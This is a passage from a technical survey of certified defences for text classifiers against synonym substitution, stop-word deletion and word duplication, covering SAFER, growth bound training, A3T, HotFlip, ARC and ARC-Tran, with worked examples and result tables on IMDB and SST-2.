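The certificate depends on how much these longer lists overlap. Suppose the lists for "movie" and "film" share 98 of their 100 words. A random draw for "movie" picks a shared word 98% of the time, and each shared word is as likely to be drawn for "film" as for "movie". Replacing "movie" with "film" can therefore change the share of votes for any label by at most two percentage points. If the adversary can replace five words, each with the same overlap, the probability that all five draws pick shared words is 0.98⁵, or about 0.904, so the vote can shift by at most 9.6 points.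 If 90% of the copies of the original review get the correct label, at least 80.4% of the copies of any edited version will too, so the majority label cannot change.

With 90 shared words instead of 98, the probability falls to 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The vote could then drop 41 points, from 90% to 49%, so the certificate fails. In general, Ye and colleagues certify a review if the correct label leads its nearest rival by more than 2q, where q is 1 minus the product of the smallest overlaps for all the words the adversary may replace. They prove that no rule based only on these vote shares can do better.

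The shares are estimated from a random sample of copies. Ye and colleagues draw 5,000 copies of each review and raise the required lead to allow for sampling error (by about 4.6 percentage points when there are two labels). This limits the chance of certifying a review that does not meet the condition to 1%. An interval bound has no such chance of error and doesn't require thousands of classifications.

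On 1,250 IMDB test reviews, with every word replaceable, the random-copy method gave a CNN 81.16% certified accuracy. Ye and colleagues ran the two interval methods on the same synonym lists and got 79.74% with Jia and colleagues' method and 78.74% with Huang and colleagues' method. Jia and colleagues themselves reported 74.2%, but they used different lists, so that figure is not comparable with the 79.74%. Random copies gained only 1.4 points over the better interval method. Their greater advantage is that they work with classifiers that interval bounds could not handle, including BERT, which reached 87.35% certified accuracy.

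A larger K makes the lists longer, so they overlap more but put less suitable words into the copies. With K = 20, the voting CNN had 88.47% clean accuracy and 65.58% certified accuracy. With K = 1,000, clean accuracy fell to 67.54%, while certified accuracy was only slightly lower, at 65.13%. At that length, chains of synonyms presumably lead to words with quite different meanings, much as they connected "good" to "bad" in the lists of Jia and colleagues.

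Later methods make the random copies differently to cover other sets of edits. *AdaptDel* deletes parts of the text at random, and its certificates on IMDB improve most for the longest quarter of the reviews. It reports certified accuracy as a curve over the permitted number of edits, since a single percentage would not show how quickly the guarantee weakens. *CluCERT* first uses a language model to cut the text to its most informative words, then certifies against a limited number of word changes in the shortened text.

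### Limiting a network's sensitivity

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, object that most certified defences assume the defender knows the attacker's synonym list, when a real attacker can use any word. The objection is fair, since a certificate for S(x) doesn't cover substitutes missing from the lists.

Their own method makes a network less sensitive to changes in the embeddings in general. They calculate a growth bound matrix M, whose entry Mᵢⱼ is an upper limit on how fast output i can change as input j changes. If an edit changes each input j by dⱼ, output i changes by at most Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|dⱼ|. For a single input with a limit of 2, replacing "movie", embedded at 0.10, with "film", embedded at 0.15, can change the output by at most 2 × 0.05 = 0.10. Training penalises large entries in M.

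*S-GBT*, from June 2026, adds limits on the second derivatives, which describe how the sensitivity itself changes from one input to another. If Tᵢⱼₖ is the limit for output i and the inputs j and k, the new bound on the change in output i is

Σ Mᵢⱼ|dⱼ| + ½ Σ Tᵢⱼₖ|dⱼ||dₖ|.

For a given network, this bound can't be tighter than the first sum alone, although *S-GBT* presents it as a tighter guarantee. M already limits the first derivatives at every input, so the first sum is a valid bound by itself, and the second sum can only add to it. The extra term may still be useful as a penalty during training, which is what the experiments test.

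They cover two kinds of network, a CNN and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the review in both directions. The abstract speaks of "certified robust accuracy", but the results table gives accuracy under three search attacks, PWWS, the genetic attack and particle swarm. The 84.3% "certified" accuracy that Bouri and Saoud claim for IMDB likewise matches the figure that *S-GBT* lists for their LSTM under particle swarm. None of these numbers is the share of reviews with a proof. Here are the IMDB results for the two methods and for interval bound propagation (IBP):

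| Model | Training | Clean | PWWS | Genetic | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | IBP | 81.7% | 75.9% | 76.0% | 75.9% |
| CNN | Growth bound matrix | 90.2% | 76.3% | 76.6% | 84.3% |
| CNN | *S-GBT* | 79.4% | 80.3% | 83.0% | 92.3% |
| LSTM | IBP | 77.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| LSTM | Growth bound matrix | 89.6% | 76.8% | 77.8% | 84.3% |
| LSTM | *S-GBT* | 88.4% | 86.1% | 85.6% | 92.4% |

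The *S-GBT* CNN's reported accuracy is higher under attack than on unedited reviews, which is possible because *S-GBT* measures accuracy under attack only on 1,000 reviews that the network had already labelled correctly, and clean accuracy on the whole test set. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of accuracy under attack for all reviews. By this estimate, the CNN loses enough clean accuracy with *S-GBT* to cancel its apparent improvement over the growth bound matrix alone. It scores 64% under PWWS, against 69% with the older method, which also scores higher under the other two attacks. The LSTM kept nearly all of its clean accuracy and still improves, from 69% to 76% under PWWS.

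These results show some resistance to substitutes from several sources, since PWWS draws on WordNet and particle swarm on HowNet. But the highest certified accuracy reported on IMDB for unlimited substitution from fixed lists is still the 87.35% that Ye and colleagues obtained with BERT in 2020.

*S-GBT* has no results for BERT or any other transformer. Its extra penalty also has no effect on some simpler designs, such as CNNs that use ReLUs and keep only the largest value from each filter, because their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The tested CNN therefore used a smooth function in place of the ReLU. The method also assumes that the edited review has as many words as the original, so it does not cover word deletion.

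## Stop-word deletion with synonyms, under a budget

Deleting a word from a review moves every later word forward by one position. The interval bounds described above depend on words staying in place, because they put a box around the choices at each position. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proposed augmented abstract adversarial training (A3T), which trains a classifier against deletions and synonym substitutions together. They also introduced a notation for combining several kinds of edit, each with its own limit.

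### Match rules, replace rules and budgets

A list of pairs, S = {(T₁, δ₁), …, (Tₙ, δₙ)}, specifies the allowed edits. Each T is a transformation (one kind of edit), and its budget δ is the maximum number of times the adversary may apply it to one text. Applying the list to a review x gives the perturbation set S(x).

A transformation consists of two rules. The match rule looks at a fixed number of neighbouring words and decides whether the edit can apply to them. The replace rule lists what may go in their place. For the three edits to movie reviews, the rules are:

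| Transformation | Match rule | Replace rule | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DelStop | a stop word | nothing | one word shorter |
| SubSyn | a word with a listed synonym | one of its synonyms | none |
| Dup | any word | the same word twice | one word longer |

A match can also cover more than one word. *Towards Robust Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Software* (Zhang, 2024) describes a transformation that matches two neighbouring words and swaps them.

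The A3T paper includes the example sentence "They are at school". If DelStop matches "are" and "at", then with δ = 1, S(x) has three members: the original, "They at school" and "They are school". With δ = 2, S(x) also includes "They school". Raising the budget to 3 would add nothing, because DelStop can delete only two words in this sentence.

All the match rules apply to the original text, and no two matches may overlap, so each original word can take part in at most one edit. The adversary can't replace a word with a synonym and then replace the synonym, or double a word and then change one of the copies.

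Each transformation has its own budget. Under {(DelStop, 2), (SubSyn, 2)}, the adversary can make up to four edits, but not three deletions and one substitution.

### Counting the edited versions

If a review has six stop words and five other words with three synonyms each, an adversary limited to {(DelStop, 2), (SubSyn, 2)} can delete up to two stop words and replace up to two of the other words. It can delete no stop words in one way, one in 6 ways and two in 15 ways, for a total of 22. It can replace no words in one way and one word in 5 × 3 = 15 ways. The five words form 10 pairs, and each pair allows 3 × 3 substitutions, so it can replace two words in 90 ways, which brings the total for substitutions to 106. Any choice of deletions can go with any choice of synonyms, so there are 22 × 106 = 2,332 possible edits, counting the one that changes nothing.

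Without budgets, each of the six stop words could be kept or deleted and each of the other five words could take any of four forms, giving 2⁶ × 4⁵ = 65,536 combinations.

In general, if a transformation matches m words, offers r replacements for each and has a budget of δ, the number of ways to apply it is

Σ C(m, j) rʲ, summed over j from 0 to δ,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j words from m. The totals for different transformations can be multiplied only if no word fits two match rules. If "the" were both a stop word and a word with a synonym, the product would wrongly include cases in which the adversary deletes and replaces the same "the".

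With a fixed budget, the number of possible edited texts grows much more slowly than without one, but it is still large for long texts. A whole IMDB review might have 40 stop words and 80 words with three synonyms each. Allowing up to two deletions and up to two substitutions would then give about 23.5 million edited texts. SST-2 uses single sentences, so a budget of two keeps the sets small enough to check in full. This limit is practical, and there is no reason to think a real adversary would stop at two edits of each kind.

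The sets in the SST-2 experiments were smaller than this example suggests, because Zhang and colleagues allowed only one substitute per word, its closest synonym in PPDB. With that rule, the review with six stop words would have 22 × 16 = 352 possible edits.

### HotFlip

Checking a few hundred versions of a sentence is practical when testing a finished classifier, but not during training, which goes through tens of thousands of examples many times. Zhang and colleagues therefore needed a quick way to find damaging edits, and one option was the attack that *HotFlip* (2017) introduced.

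HotFlip estimates the effect of an edit from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the network's loss changes as each input number changes. The attack looks for edits that raise the loss. To apply the gradient to words, HotFlip represents each word as a list with one place for every word in the vocabulary. The list has a 1 in the word's own place and a 0 everywhere else. Replacing word a with word b changes the 1 in a's place to 0 and the 0 in b's place to 1. As *OutFlip* (2021) sets out for whole words, the estimated change in the loss L from making this replacement at position i is

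∂L/∂xᵢ,b − ∂L/∂xᵢ,a.

The attack chooses the replacement with the largest estimated increase.

For example, suppose "movie" has the single-number embedding 0.10 and "film" has 0.15, and the loss rises at a rate of 4 per unit at that position. Replacing "movie" with "film" should then raise the loss by about 4 × 0.05 = 0.20. A substitute at 0.08 should lower it by about 0.08, so "film" is the better substitute for the attack. The program gets the gradient for every position by running the network once forwards and once backwards, so it can compare all the substitutions without classifying any of the edited texts.

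But the gradient describes the loss only near the original embedding. The loss might rise at first and then fall on the way to the embedding of "film", in which case the estimate is wrong. This is one reason HotFlip can miss edits that an exhaustive check finds.

HotFlip, originally a method for changing letters, treats a deletion as a series of replacements. When it is applied to words, deleting "are" from "They are at school" means replacing "are" with "at", "at" with "school", and "school" with a blank. The estimated effect of the deletion is the sum of the estimated effects of these three replacements. This is probably less reliable than the estimate for one synonym, because a deletion near the start of a sentence changes almost every position at once.

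The attack combines several edits using a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising texts after each edit and tries further edits on each. The A3T code published by Zhang and colleagues includes a version of HotFlip for their transformations. It goes through the transformations in the order the user lists them, which can affect which texts the attack finds but does not change S(x).

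### How A3T divides the edits

Ideally, training would minimise the largest loss on any text in S(x), averaged over the training reviews. In symbols, it would look for the network settings θ that minimise the average of

max L(z, y), taken over all z in S(x).

Finding that maximum exactly would require trying every edited version. A search may find a maximum that is too low, while interval bounds may give one that is too high. Zhang and colleagues observed that the two methods suit different edits. A search can handle any transformation, including deletion. Bounds work well for synonyms because a substitution leaves every other word in its place.

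A3T uses each method where it works better. For a training review, the program:

1. splits the list of transformations in two, with DelStop and Dup in one part and SubSyn in the other;
2. searches the deletions and duplications and keeps the k most damaging texts it finds;
3. puts a box around each word and its allowed synonyms in each of these texts, and uses interval bounds to calculate an upper limit on the loss;
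4. trains the network on the largest of these limits.

For "The plot of the film is dull", the search might return "Plot of film is dull". The interval method then covers the synonyms of "plot", "film" and "dull" in that sentence. Because the deletions have already happened, each remaining word has a definite position, and so does the box that covers its synonyms.

The result can be higher or lower than the true maximum loss. Suppose the search keeps one text, and the interval method shows that no choice of synonyms can raise that text's loss above 1.3. If the worst edit in S(x) starts from the same deletions, the true maximum is at most 1.3, and training on 1.3 is, if anything, too cautious. But if the search missed another deletion that allows a loss of 1.5, the training target is too low.

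A low A3T loss therefore does not certify that a model is robust. Proving robustness to deletions requires other techniques, such as those in *CERT-ED* (2024) and the later part of Zhang's thesis.

### Results on SST-2

The experiments used three perturbation sets, all with synonym substitution and a budget of two for each transformation. A normally trained CNN had a clean accuracy of 82.4%. The table gives its exhaustive accuracy on each set, along with the results for A3T(search), the stronger of the two versions of the method:

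| Allowed edits | Normal training | A3T(search) |
|---|---|---|
| DelStop and SubSyn | 64.4% | 71.2% |
| Dup and SubSyn | 47.9% | 62.7% |
| DelStop, Dup and SubSyn | 42.4% | 59.8% |

With stop-word deletions and synonym substitutions allowed, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 64.4%. It labelled the other 18% of test sentences correctly in their original form but got at least one edited version wrong. A3T raised exhaustive accuracy by 6.8 percentage points against these two edits and by 17.4 points when word duplication was also allowed, though it somewhat reduced accuracy on unedited sentences.

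The damage from deleting stop words is harder to isolate because none of the three sets allows deletions alone or synonyms alone. The closest comparison is between the second and third rows, which differ only in DelStop. Adding DelStop lowered the ordinary network's exhaustive accuracy by 5.5 points. The drop might be larger without duplication, because some sentences that the network already misclassifies when a word is duplicated could also be misclassified when a stop word is deleted.

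Synonyms may well account for much of the fall in the first row. Huang and colleagues had earlier found, on the same treebank, that synonyms alone lowered a normally trained CNN's accuracy by 15 points, although the network, the synonym lists and the budget were different. The adversarial example that Zhang and colleagues print for the set with deletions also changes the label through synonyms alone, so it shows that the network was fragile but not that deletions did any harm.

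### Which words count as stop words

Whether the original label still holds after a deletion depends mainly on the list of stop words. Zhang and colleagues' list contained only "and", "the", "a", "to" and "of". Their example sentence, "They are at school", contains none of these words, so DelStop would have left it unchanged in their experiments.

Most lists are far longer. *Stop words*, a textbook chapter on text analysis, compares three common ones for English:

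- Snowball, with 175 words;
- SMART, with 571, from a document-retrieval system that Cornell University developed in the 1960s;
- Stopwords ISO, with 1,298.

SMART includes "isn't", "wasn't", "doesn't", "didn't", "can't" and "won't". The list in *Stop Words*, from TIBCO's software documentation, contains "no", "nor" and "not", as well as "few", "more" and "most". According to eccenca's *Remove default stop words*, the default filter in another software product reduces "To be or not to be, that is the question" to "To" and "question".

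These lists suit the purpose for which people made them. Someone searching for documents about fir trees loses little if the search engine ignores "not", and ignoring common words saves computing time. In a review, the same word can decide whether the writer liked the film. Consider this short review:

"The script has no wit and the cast has no charm."

If the adversary uses TIBCO's list with a budget of two, S(x) includes:

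"The script has wit and the cast has charm."

The edited review is grammatical and clearly positive, so training against this perturbation set would teach a classifier to ignore "no".

A stop-word list built by counting words can still include words that carry sentiment. *Stop words* ranks the words in Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales by frequency and finds "not" in 25th place, "very" in 59th and "no" in 61st. "Great", "good" and "beautiful" are all in the top hundred. The chapter recommends starting with about 20 words and adding ten at a time until unsuitable words appear. The first extension would add "not", which is already unsuitable for sentiment classification.

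Even carefully made stop-word lists can have odd contents. The chapter reports that Nothman, Qin and Yurchak examined 52 lists in open-source software in 2018 and found the misspelling "fify", informative words such as "cry" and "computer", and a list that included "has" but not "does". A paper that uses stop-word deletion therefore defines its perturbation set only if it gives the list.

Deleting "very" is less serious than deleting "not". "A very good film" becomes "a good film", which is weaker praise but still labeled positive, and "not very good" becomes "not good", which is harsher but still labeled negative.

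The five-word list in the A3T experiments avoids all these words, and most of its deletions really are harmless. "The plot of the film is dull" has the same meaning without either "the". But there is at least one exception:

"The film has a few good jokes."

Deleting "a" gives:

"The film has few good jokes."

The first sentence is mild praise and the second is a complaint. Deleting "a" from "a little charm" has the same effect. Such cases are probably rare in SST-2 and could hardly account for an 18-point fall. Still, a word with almost no meaning of its own can change the meaning of its neighbour, so no list of single words can guarantee that a deletion is safe.

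Removing every word on the list from every review before classification would make any classifier immune to DelStop, because the original and all its shortened versions would become identical. With the five-word list, this would probably reduce accuracy only slightly, apart from cases like "a few". With TIBCO's list, however, the classifier would receive the same text for "no charm" and "charm".

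### When a deletion ought to lower confidence

Training a classifier to ignore missing words could make it ignore the loss of words that matter. Welbl, Huang and colleagues studied this opposite fault, in which a classifier becomes more confident as text is deleted, in *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions* (2020).

Their task was natural language inference, in which a classifier takes a premise and a hypothesis and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the premise is "A little boy in a blue shirt holding a toy" and the hypothesis is "A boy dressed in blue holds a toy". The classifier predicted with 86.4% confidence that the premise implied the hypothesis. After Welbl and colleagues deleted some words from the premise, the confidence rose to 91.9%, although the premise now contained less evidence for the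 hypothesis.

For a fifth of the test examples in SNLI, a large collection of premise-hypothesis pairs, a search could delete 78% or more of the premise without lowering the classifier's confidence. For these examples, the classifier must have been relying on the few remaining words or on the hypothesis alone.

Welbl and colleagues proposed a rule to exclude this behaviour. S(x) contains every text that results from deleting any number of words from the premise, with no stop list and no budget. If ŷ is the label predicted for the full text, then

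P(ŷ | z) ≤ P(ŷ | x) for every z in S(x).

DelStop's robustness standard differs from this rule because it concerns only the label. If deleting "the" raises a classifier's confidence in the correct label from 90% to 91%, the classifier meets the standard but breaks the rule. If its confidence falls to 89%, it satisfies both.

Welbl and colleagues used interval bounds to prove that the rule held for all possible deletions. Their network ignores word order, so removing one word doesn't shift the others. They compared several training methods on SNLI. The last two columns of the table count only examples that the classifier also labelled correctly.

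| Training | Accuracy | Search finds no violation | Proof succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.22% | 3.36% | 2.83% |
| Adversarial, with beam search | 76.09% | 23.76% | 5.48% |
| On the bound | 75.51% | 19.26% | 18.36% |

The rule held for the ordinary classifier on at most 3.36% of the examples. Training on the bound raised the share of examples where the rule provably held from 2.83% to 18.36%, and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. On MultiNLI, another dataset, with longer premises, that share rose from 7.77% to 17.44%, but accuracy fell from 60.00% to 44.95%.

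Adversarial training scores poorly on the proofs, but on short texts this is mostly because the bounds are loose. For texts of up to 12 words, Welbl and colleagues could check every deletion. The adversarially trained classifier obeyed the rule on 31.90% of these texts, although the proof method succeeded on only 5.13%. The classifier trained on the bound obeyed it on 20.68%, so the adversarially trained one was better by this standard. The researchers could not check every deletion on the full set. Even for 300 examples, with a limit of 200,000 versions each, the exhaustive search took more than 12 hours, while the proofs took three seconds.

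*Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering* (2022) describes a more direct remedy for a related task, question answering. The training included passages with the relevant text deleted, for which the correct answer was "unknown". The retrained models answered "unknown" on more than 90% of passages with such deletions, and did about as well on intact passages as models with ordinary training.

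The rule that confidence must never rise when words are deleted would not suit movie reviews. "A moving film, despite a clumsy ending" is a positive review with one criticism. Deleting "despite a clumsy ending" should make a good classifier more confident that the review is positive. Welbl and colleagues recognise a similar exception for words such as "somewhat". Such words were very rare in their data, but movie reviewers often qualify their opinions. Deleting "somewhat" from "somewhat dull" should make the phrase more clearly negative.

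## Word duplication and other edits that change a review's length

In a 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues allowed up to two word duplications and two synonym substitutions per sentence. In one example, a normally trained classifier correctly labelled the SST-2 sentence "this is pretty dicey material ." negative, but labelled "this becomes pretty pretty dicey material . ." positive. The edits replace "is" with "becomes" and double "pretty" and the full stop, which the classifier treats as a word. The edited sentence is clumsy, but few readers would think it positive.

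"Becomes" is a loose synonym for "is", and the example doesn't show whether the label would have changed without that substitution. The two doubled words make the sentence longer, which is a separate problem for anyone trying to prove that a classifier is robust.

### Why boxes fail when words shift

Like deletion, duplication shifts every later word, so the boxes used for synonyms no longer match the positions. Each position can hold several different words from the review. In the example, the fifth word is "material", but it becomes "dicey" after one earlier duplication and can become "pretty" after two, so a box for the fifth position has to contain all three words.

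The proof then has to cover every combination of words from these boxes, including many that no duplication produces. Suppose the third position holds "pretty", as in the original, and the fourth also holds "pretty", as it would after a duplication. The fifth and sixth positions hold "material" and the full stop, as in the original. The text is then:

"this is pretty pretty material ."

This text no longer contains "dicey", although the adversary cannot delete that word. A good classifier should probably label the text positive, and that correct label would make the proof fail on the original sentence, even though the text is outside S(x).

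An LSTM avoids this problem because it processes the words in order without numbering them. It keeps a state, which is a list of numbers that summarises the words so far. The next state depends only on the current state and the next word.

### ARC on "to the movie"

Zhang and colleagues used this property in abstract recursive certification (ARC), which follows the states that an LSTM can reach instead of the words that can fill each position. Their example is the fragment "to the movie". The adversary may delete either "to" or "the", and may replace "movie" with "film" or "movies". With a budget of one for each kind of edit, S(x) has nine members:

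| Deleted word | "movie" kept | "film" | "movies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | to the movie | to the film | to the movies |
| "to" | the movie | the film | the movies |
| "the" | to movie | to film | to movies |

The nine texts contain 21 words, so running the LSTM on each text separately takes 21 steps. Many of these steps are repeats. All three texts in the first row begin with "to the", so the program can store the state after those words and reuse it. Doing this for every shared beginning reduces the work to 12 steps.

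This saving isn't enough for long texts, because the number of different beginnings still multiplies with every choice. ARC therefore groups the states by two things, the number of original words it has dealt with and the number of edits of each kind it has used. It replaces each group with one interval for every number in the state. For "to the movie", the calculation goes as follows:

1. ARC starts from the LSTM's initial state, with no edits used.
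2. At "to", it either reads the word or deletes it. Deletion leaves the initial state unchanged, but ARC records that it has used one deletion.
3. At "the", there is one state with no deletions, reached by reading "to the". There are two states with one deletion, reached by reading "the" alone or "to" alone. ARC joins these two into one set of intervals.
4. At "movie", it continues from both groups. For each, it reads "movie" once, and then reads a box containing "film" and "movies" to cover the substitution.

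There are now four groups of final states, covering one text with no edits, two with only a substitution, two with only a deletion and four with both, or nine texts in total. ARC joins the groups and passes the resulting intervals through the rest of the classifier. If every possible score falls on the correct side of zero, all nine texts get the right label. The calculation takes seven LSTM steps, though each step with intervals takes about as much computation as two ordinary ones because it produces both a lower and an upper bound.

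The same rule applies at every word of a longer text. Let H(j, d, s) be the intervals for the first j words of the original after exactly d deletions and s substitutions. ARC builds them by joining up to three results:

- LSTM(xⱼ, H(j−1, d, s)), which reads word j unchanged;
- H(j−1, d−1, s), if word j is a stop word that the adversary may delete;
- LSTM(synonyms of xⱼ, H(j−1, d, s−1)), if word j has listed synonyms.

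To allow duplication, ARC also counts the duplications used and adds a result in which the LSTM reads xⱼ twice. The rule doesn't use the word's position in the edited text, so it doesn't matter that duplication moves the later words.

ARC counts the edits, so no path through its calculation exceeds a budget. The box and simplex methods for synonyms both had to cover some points that needed too many substitutions. ARC loses precision when it joins states. If one number in the state lies in [1, 2] for some texts and in [10, 12] for others, the joined interval is [1, 12]. This interval includes values such as 5 that none of those texts can produce, and the rest of the proof has to account for them.

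### Cost on long texts

Two transformations with a budget of two each allow nine combinations of edit counts, from none of either to two of both. ARC therefore stores at most nine groups for each word of the original text, or about 180 for a 20-word sentence and 1,800 for a 200-word review.

The number of possible edited texts grows much faster with length than the computation ARC needs. An adversary who can duplicate up to two words has 211 ways to choose them in a 20-word sentence and 20,101 ways in a 200-word review, not counting synonym substitutions. The number of texts therefore grows roughly 95 times when the length grows ten times, while ARC needs only ten times as much computation.

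For fixed budgets, the computation therefore takes time proportional to the length of the text. Raising the budgets makes it slower because there are more possible counts to consider. Two budgets of five give 36 instead of nine.

ARC also handles a bidirectional LSTM by repeating the calculation on the reversed text with the match and replace rules reversed. A Tree-LSTM, which combines words and phrases according to the sentence's grammar, requires more computation. When two phrases join, ARC has to consider every way of dividing the edits between them, so the computation grows with the square of the number of possible edit counts.

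### Results on SST-2

Zhang and colleagues trained LSTMs to minimize a mixture of the ordinary loss and ARC's upper bound on the loss, much as Jia and colleagues had done for synonyms. They compared these models with LSTMs trained normally, with data augmentation, or on edits found by HotFlip. Each transformation could be applied at most twice per review. All figures are percentages of the SST-2 test set.

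| Allowed edits | Training | Clean | Under HotFlip | Exhaustive | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DelStop and SubSyn | Normal | 84.6 | 71.9 | 68.9 | 4.6 |
| | Data augmentation | 84.0 | 77.0 | 74.4 | 5.5 |
| | HotFlip | 84.0 | 78.7 | 74.6 | 4.3 |
| | ARC | 82.5 | 77.8 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| Dup and SubSyn | Normal | 84.6 | 64.0 | 55.1 | 0.5 |
| | Data augmentation | 84.7 | 70.2 | 61.5 | 0.3 |
| | HotFlip | 82.5 | 75.9 | 62.0 | 0.0 |
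| | ARC | 80.2 | 70.0 | 64.0 | 55.4 |
| DelStop and Dup | Normal | 84.6 | 73.7 | 65.2 | 1.2 |
| | Data augmentation | 84.5 | 75.4 | 68.3 | 0.4 |
| | HotFlip | 84.4 | 80.6 | 68.7 | 0.0 |
| | ARC | 82.6 | 78.6 | 74.6 | 69.4 |

Combining word duplication with synonym substitution lowers the normally trained LSTM's accuracy the most, by 29.5 percentage points. This doesn't mean that doubling a word is more harmful than deleting one, because the adversary can double any word but can delete only a few stop words. In a 20-word sentence with three stop words, there are 211 ways to double up to two words and only seven ways to delete up to two.

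In all three sets, the HotFlip-trained network has the highest accuracy under HotFlip, while the ARC-trained network has the highest exhaustive accuracy. Anyone who tested only with HotFlip would choose the wrong network each time. A bidirectional LSTM gives a more extreme result. With deletion and duplication allowed, HotFlip training gave it 79.1% accuracy under HotFlip but only 55.7% exhaustive accuracy, almost ten points below a normally trained network of the same kind. Huang and colleagues had found little of this false security with synonyms alone, but it appears when the edits change the length of the text, presumably because HotFlip's estimate then has to account for many words moving at once.

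ARC's advantage over simple data augmentation is smaller. It raised exhaustive accuracy by 2.6 points for deletion with synonyms, 2.5 for duplication with synonyms and 6.3 for deletion with duplication. For duplication with synonyms, it also lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points, so it is worth using there only if the user needs a proof of robustness.

The Tree-LSTM results come from the full treebank, where sentences have one of five labels from very negative to very positive. A normally trained network had 50.3% clean accuracy and 17.9% exhaustive accuracy against word duplication combined with synonym substitution. ARC training changed these to 46.1% and 37.6%, with a certified accuracy of 17.1%. Assuming that edits preserve the label is riskier with five labels, since an edit that only softens a sentence could move it from "very negative" to "negative". Some of the failures may therefore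 be reasonable changes of label.

### What the certified figures measure

The low certified figures for normally trained networks mostly reflect loose bounds. With deletions and synonym substitutions allowed, the ordinary LSTM classified every edited version correctly for 68.9% of the sentences, but ARC could prove this for only 4.6%. Another program, POPQORN, certified 28% of the first 100 SST-2 sentences for a normally trained network with up to three synonym substitutions, compared with ARC's 5%.

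On an ARC-trained network the order was reversed. Certified accuracy was 67% with ARC and 22% with POPQORN, which crashed on 45% of those sentences. POPQORN also took an average of 12.7 minutes per sentence, compared with 0.17 seconds for ARC. Training a network on a bound makes it easier to certify with that bound, so certified accuracy partly depends on how well the network matches the bound.

Zhang and colleagues also combined ARC with A3T, using intervals for duplications and trying the synonym substitutions one by one. The resulting network was more robust by the exhaustive check than one trained with ordinary ARC, even though far fewer of its predictions could be proved robust. Exhaustive accuracy rose from 64.0% to 66.7%, while certified accuracy fell from 55.4% to 15.9%. Clean accuracy rose from 80.2% to 82.6%.

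Zhang and colleagues report that ARC's LSTM beat A3T's CNN by 6.8 points of exhaustive accuracy for deletion with synonyms and by 6.3 for duplication with synonyms. But they used the A3T version that searches with HotFlip. The stronger version had reached 71.2% and 62.7% on these two sets in 2020, which reduces the gains to 5.8 and 1.3 points. A normally trained LSTM also scores 4.5 and 7.2 points higher than a normally trained CNN, so most of ARC's lead on the set with duplications could come from the type of network. ARC's clearer advantage is that it provides proofs, which A3T does not.

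### Raising the budget to five

An exhaustive check soon becomes impossible as the budgets rise. Zhang and colleagues trained their LSTM for two duplications and two substitutions, then tested it on budgets from one to five without retraining.

| Budget for each edit | Under HotFlip | Exhaustive | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.2% | 67.3% | 63.7% |
| 2 | 70.0% | 64.0% | 55.4% |
| 3 | 68.9% | 61.9% | 49.5% |
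| 4 | 67.9% | not measured | 45.0% |
| 5 | 67.6% | not measured | 41.7% |

At a budget of five, the largest perturbation set had about 10¹⁰ members, and ARC still certified 41.7% of the sentences. ARC took an average of 3.6 minutes to process the whole test set on one graphics processor. The LSTM's exhaustive accuracy at this budget must lie between 41.7% and 67.6%, a range of 25.9 points, compared with 7.5 points at a budget of one.

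Large budgets also allow edits that are not slight. The adversary could double five words of a ten-word sentence and replace the other five, leaving no word unedited. A proof for such a set of edits covers many texts that are not small variations on the original.

### Whole reviews with a synonym budget

The tests on IMDB allowed only synonym substitutions, so they don't show how well ARC works against deletions and duplications in long reviews. However, they show what a training method gains by assuming that the adversary can make only a few edits. Zhang and colleagues trained one bidirectional LSTM for a single substitution and another for two. They compared both with a network trained by the method of Jia and colleagues, which assumes that the adversary can replace every word, and with ASCC, a 2021 method that uses the gradient to look for the most damaging mixture of a word's synonyms.

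| Budget | Training | Clean | Exhaustive | Certified by ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jia and colleagues | 76.8% | 71.0% | 67.0% |
| 1 | ASCC | 82.8% | 81.5% | 0.0% |
| 1 | ARC | 87.7% | 82.6% | 77.8% |
| 2 | Jia and colleagues | 76.8% | 68.3% | 64.8% |
| 2 | ASCC | 82.8% | 80.8% | 0.0% |
| 2 | ARC | 86.3% | 78.2% | 71.0% |

ARC beats the method of Jia and colleagues in every column, but its networks have to withstand only two substitutions rather than any number, so they don't have to give up as much accuracy. The table doesn't include results for ARC-trained networks when the adversary replaces twenty words.

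ASCC also trains for any number of substitutions, yet at a budget of two its exhaustive accuracy was only two points below its clean accuracy and 2.6 points above ARC's. ARC could not certify any reviews for ASCC's network, so the only proof of that network's robustness came from the exhaustive check, which is feasible only because the budgets are so small.

Zhang and colleagues also compared ARC with SAFER, the random-copy method of Ye and colleagues, using SAFER's synonym lists. On an ARC-trained LSTM, with up to two substitutions, ARC certified 79.6% of reviews and SAFER 86.7%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because an ARC certificate is a proof about the LSTM itself, while a SAFER certificate concerns the majority vote over thousands of randomly reworded copies. A SAFER certificate also has a small chance of error, which Zhang and colleagues set at 1%.

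The difference is clearest for an LSTM trained by data augmentation, where ARC certified 0.1% of reviews at a budget of two and SAFER certified 89.7%. Both results can be correct, because a single prediction may be hard to bound even when the vote over many copies of the review is very stable. SAFER covers only substitutions, and Zhang and colleagues left its extension to deletions and duplications for later work.

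### Word positions in a transformer

ARC depends on a network that carries one state from word to word. Most current language models are transformers, which instead use an operation called attention. To process a word, a transformer compares it with other words, gives each a weight and takes a weighted average of numbers computed from them. In a decoder-only transformer, the type used in GPT models, each word can attend only to itself and earlier words.

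Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2024) adapted ARC to a network of this type in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, calling the result ARC-Tran. They had to solve two problems.

Attention by itself ignores word order, so a transformer adds numbers representing each word's position to its embedding. In "to the", the second word enters the network as the embedding of "the" plus the numbers for position 2. If the adversary deletes "to", "the" moves to position 1 and needs the numbers for position 1. ARC as designed for LSTMs would store the old sum, which is wrong after the deletion. ARC-Tran keeps the embedding and the position numbers separate, and adds them only after calculating, from the count of edits, how many earlier words have been inserted or removed.

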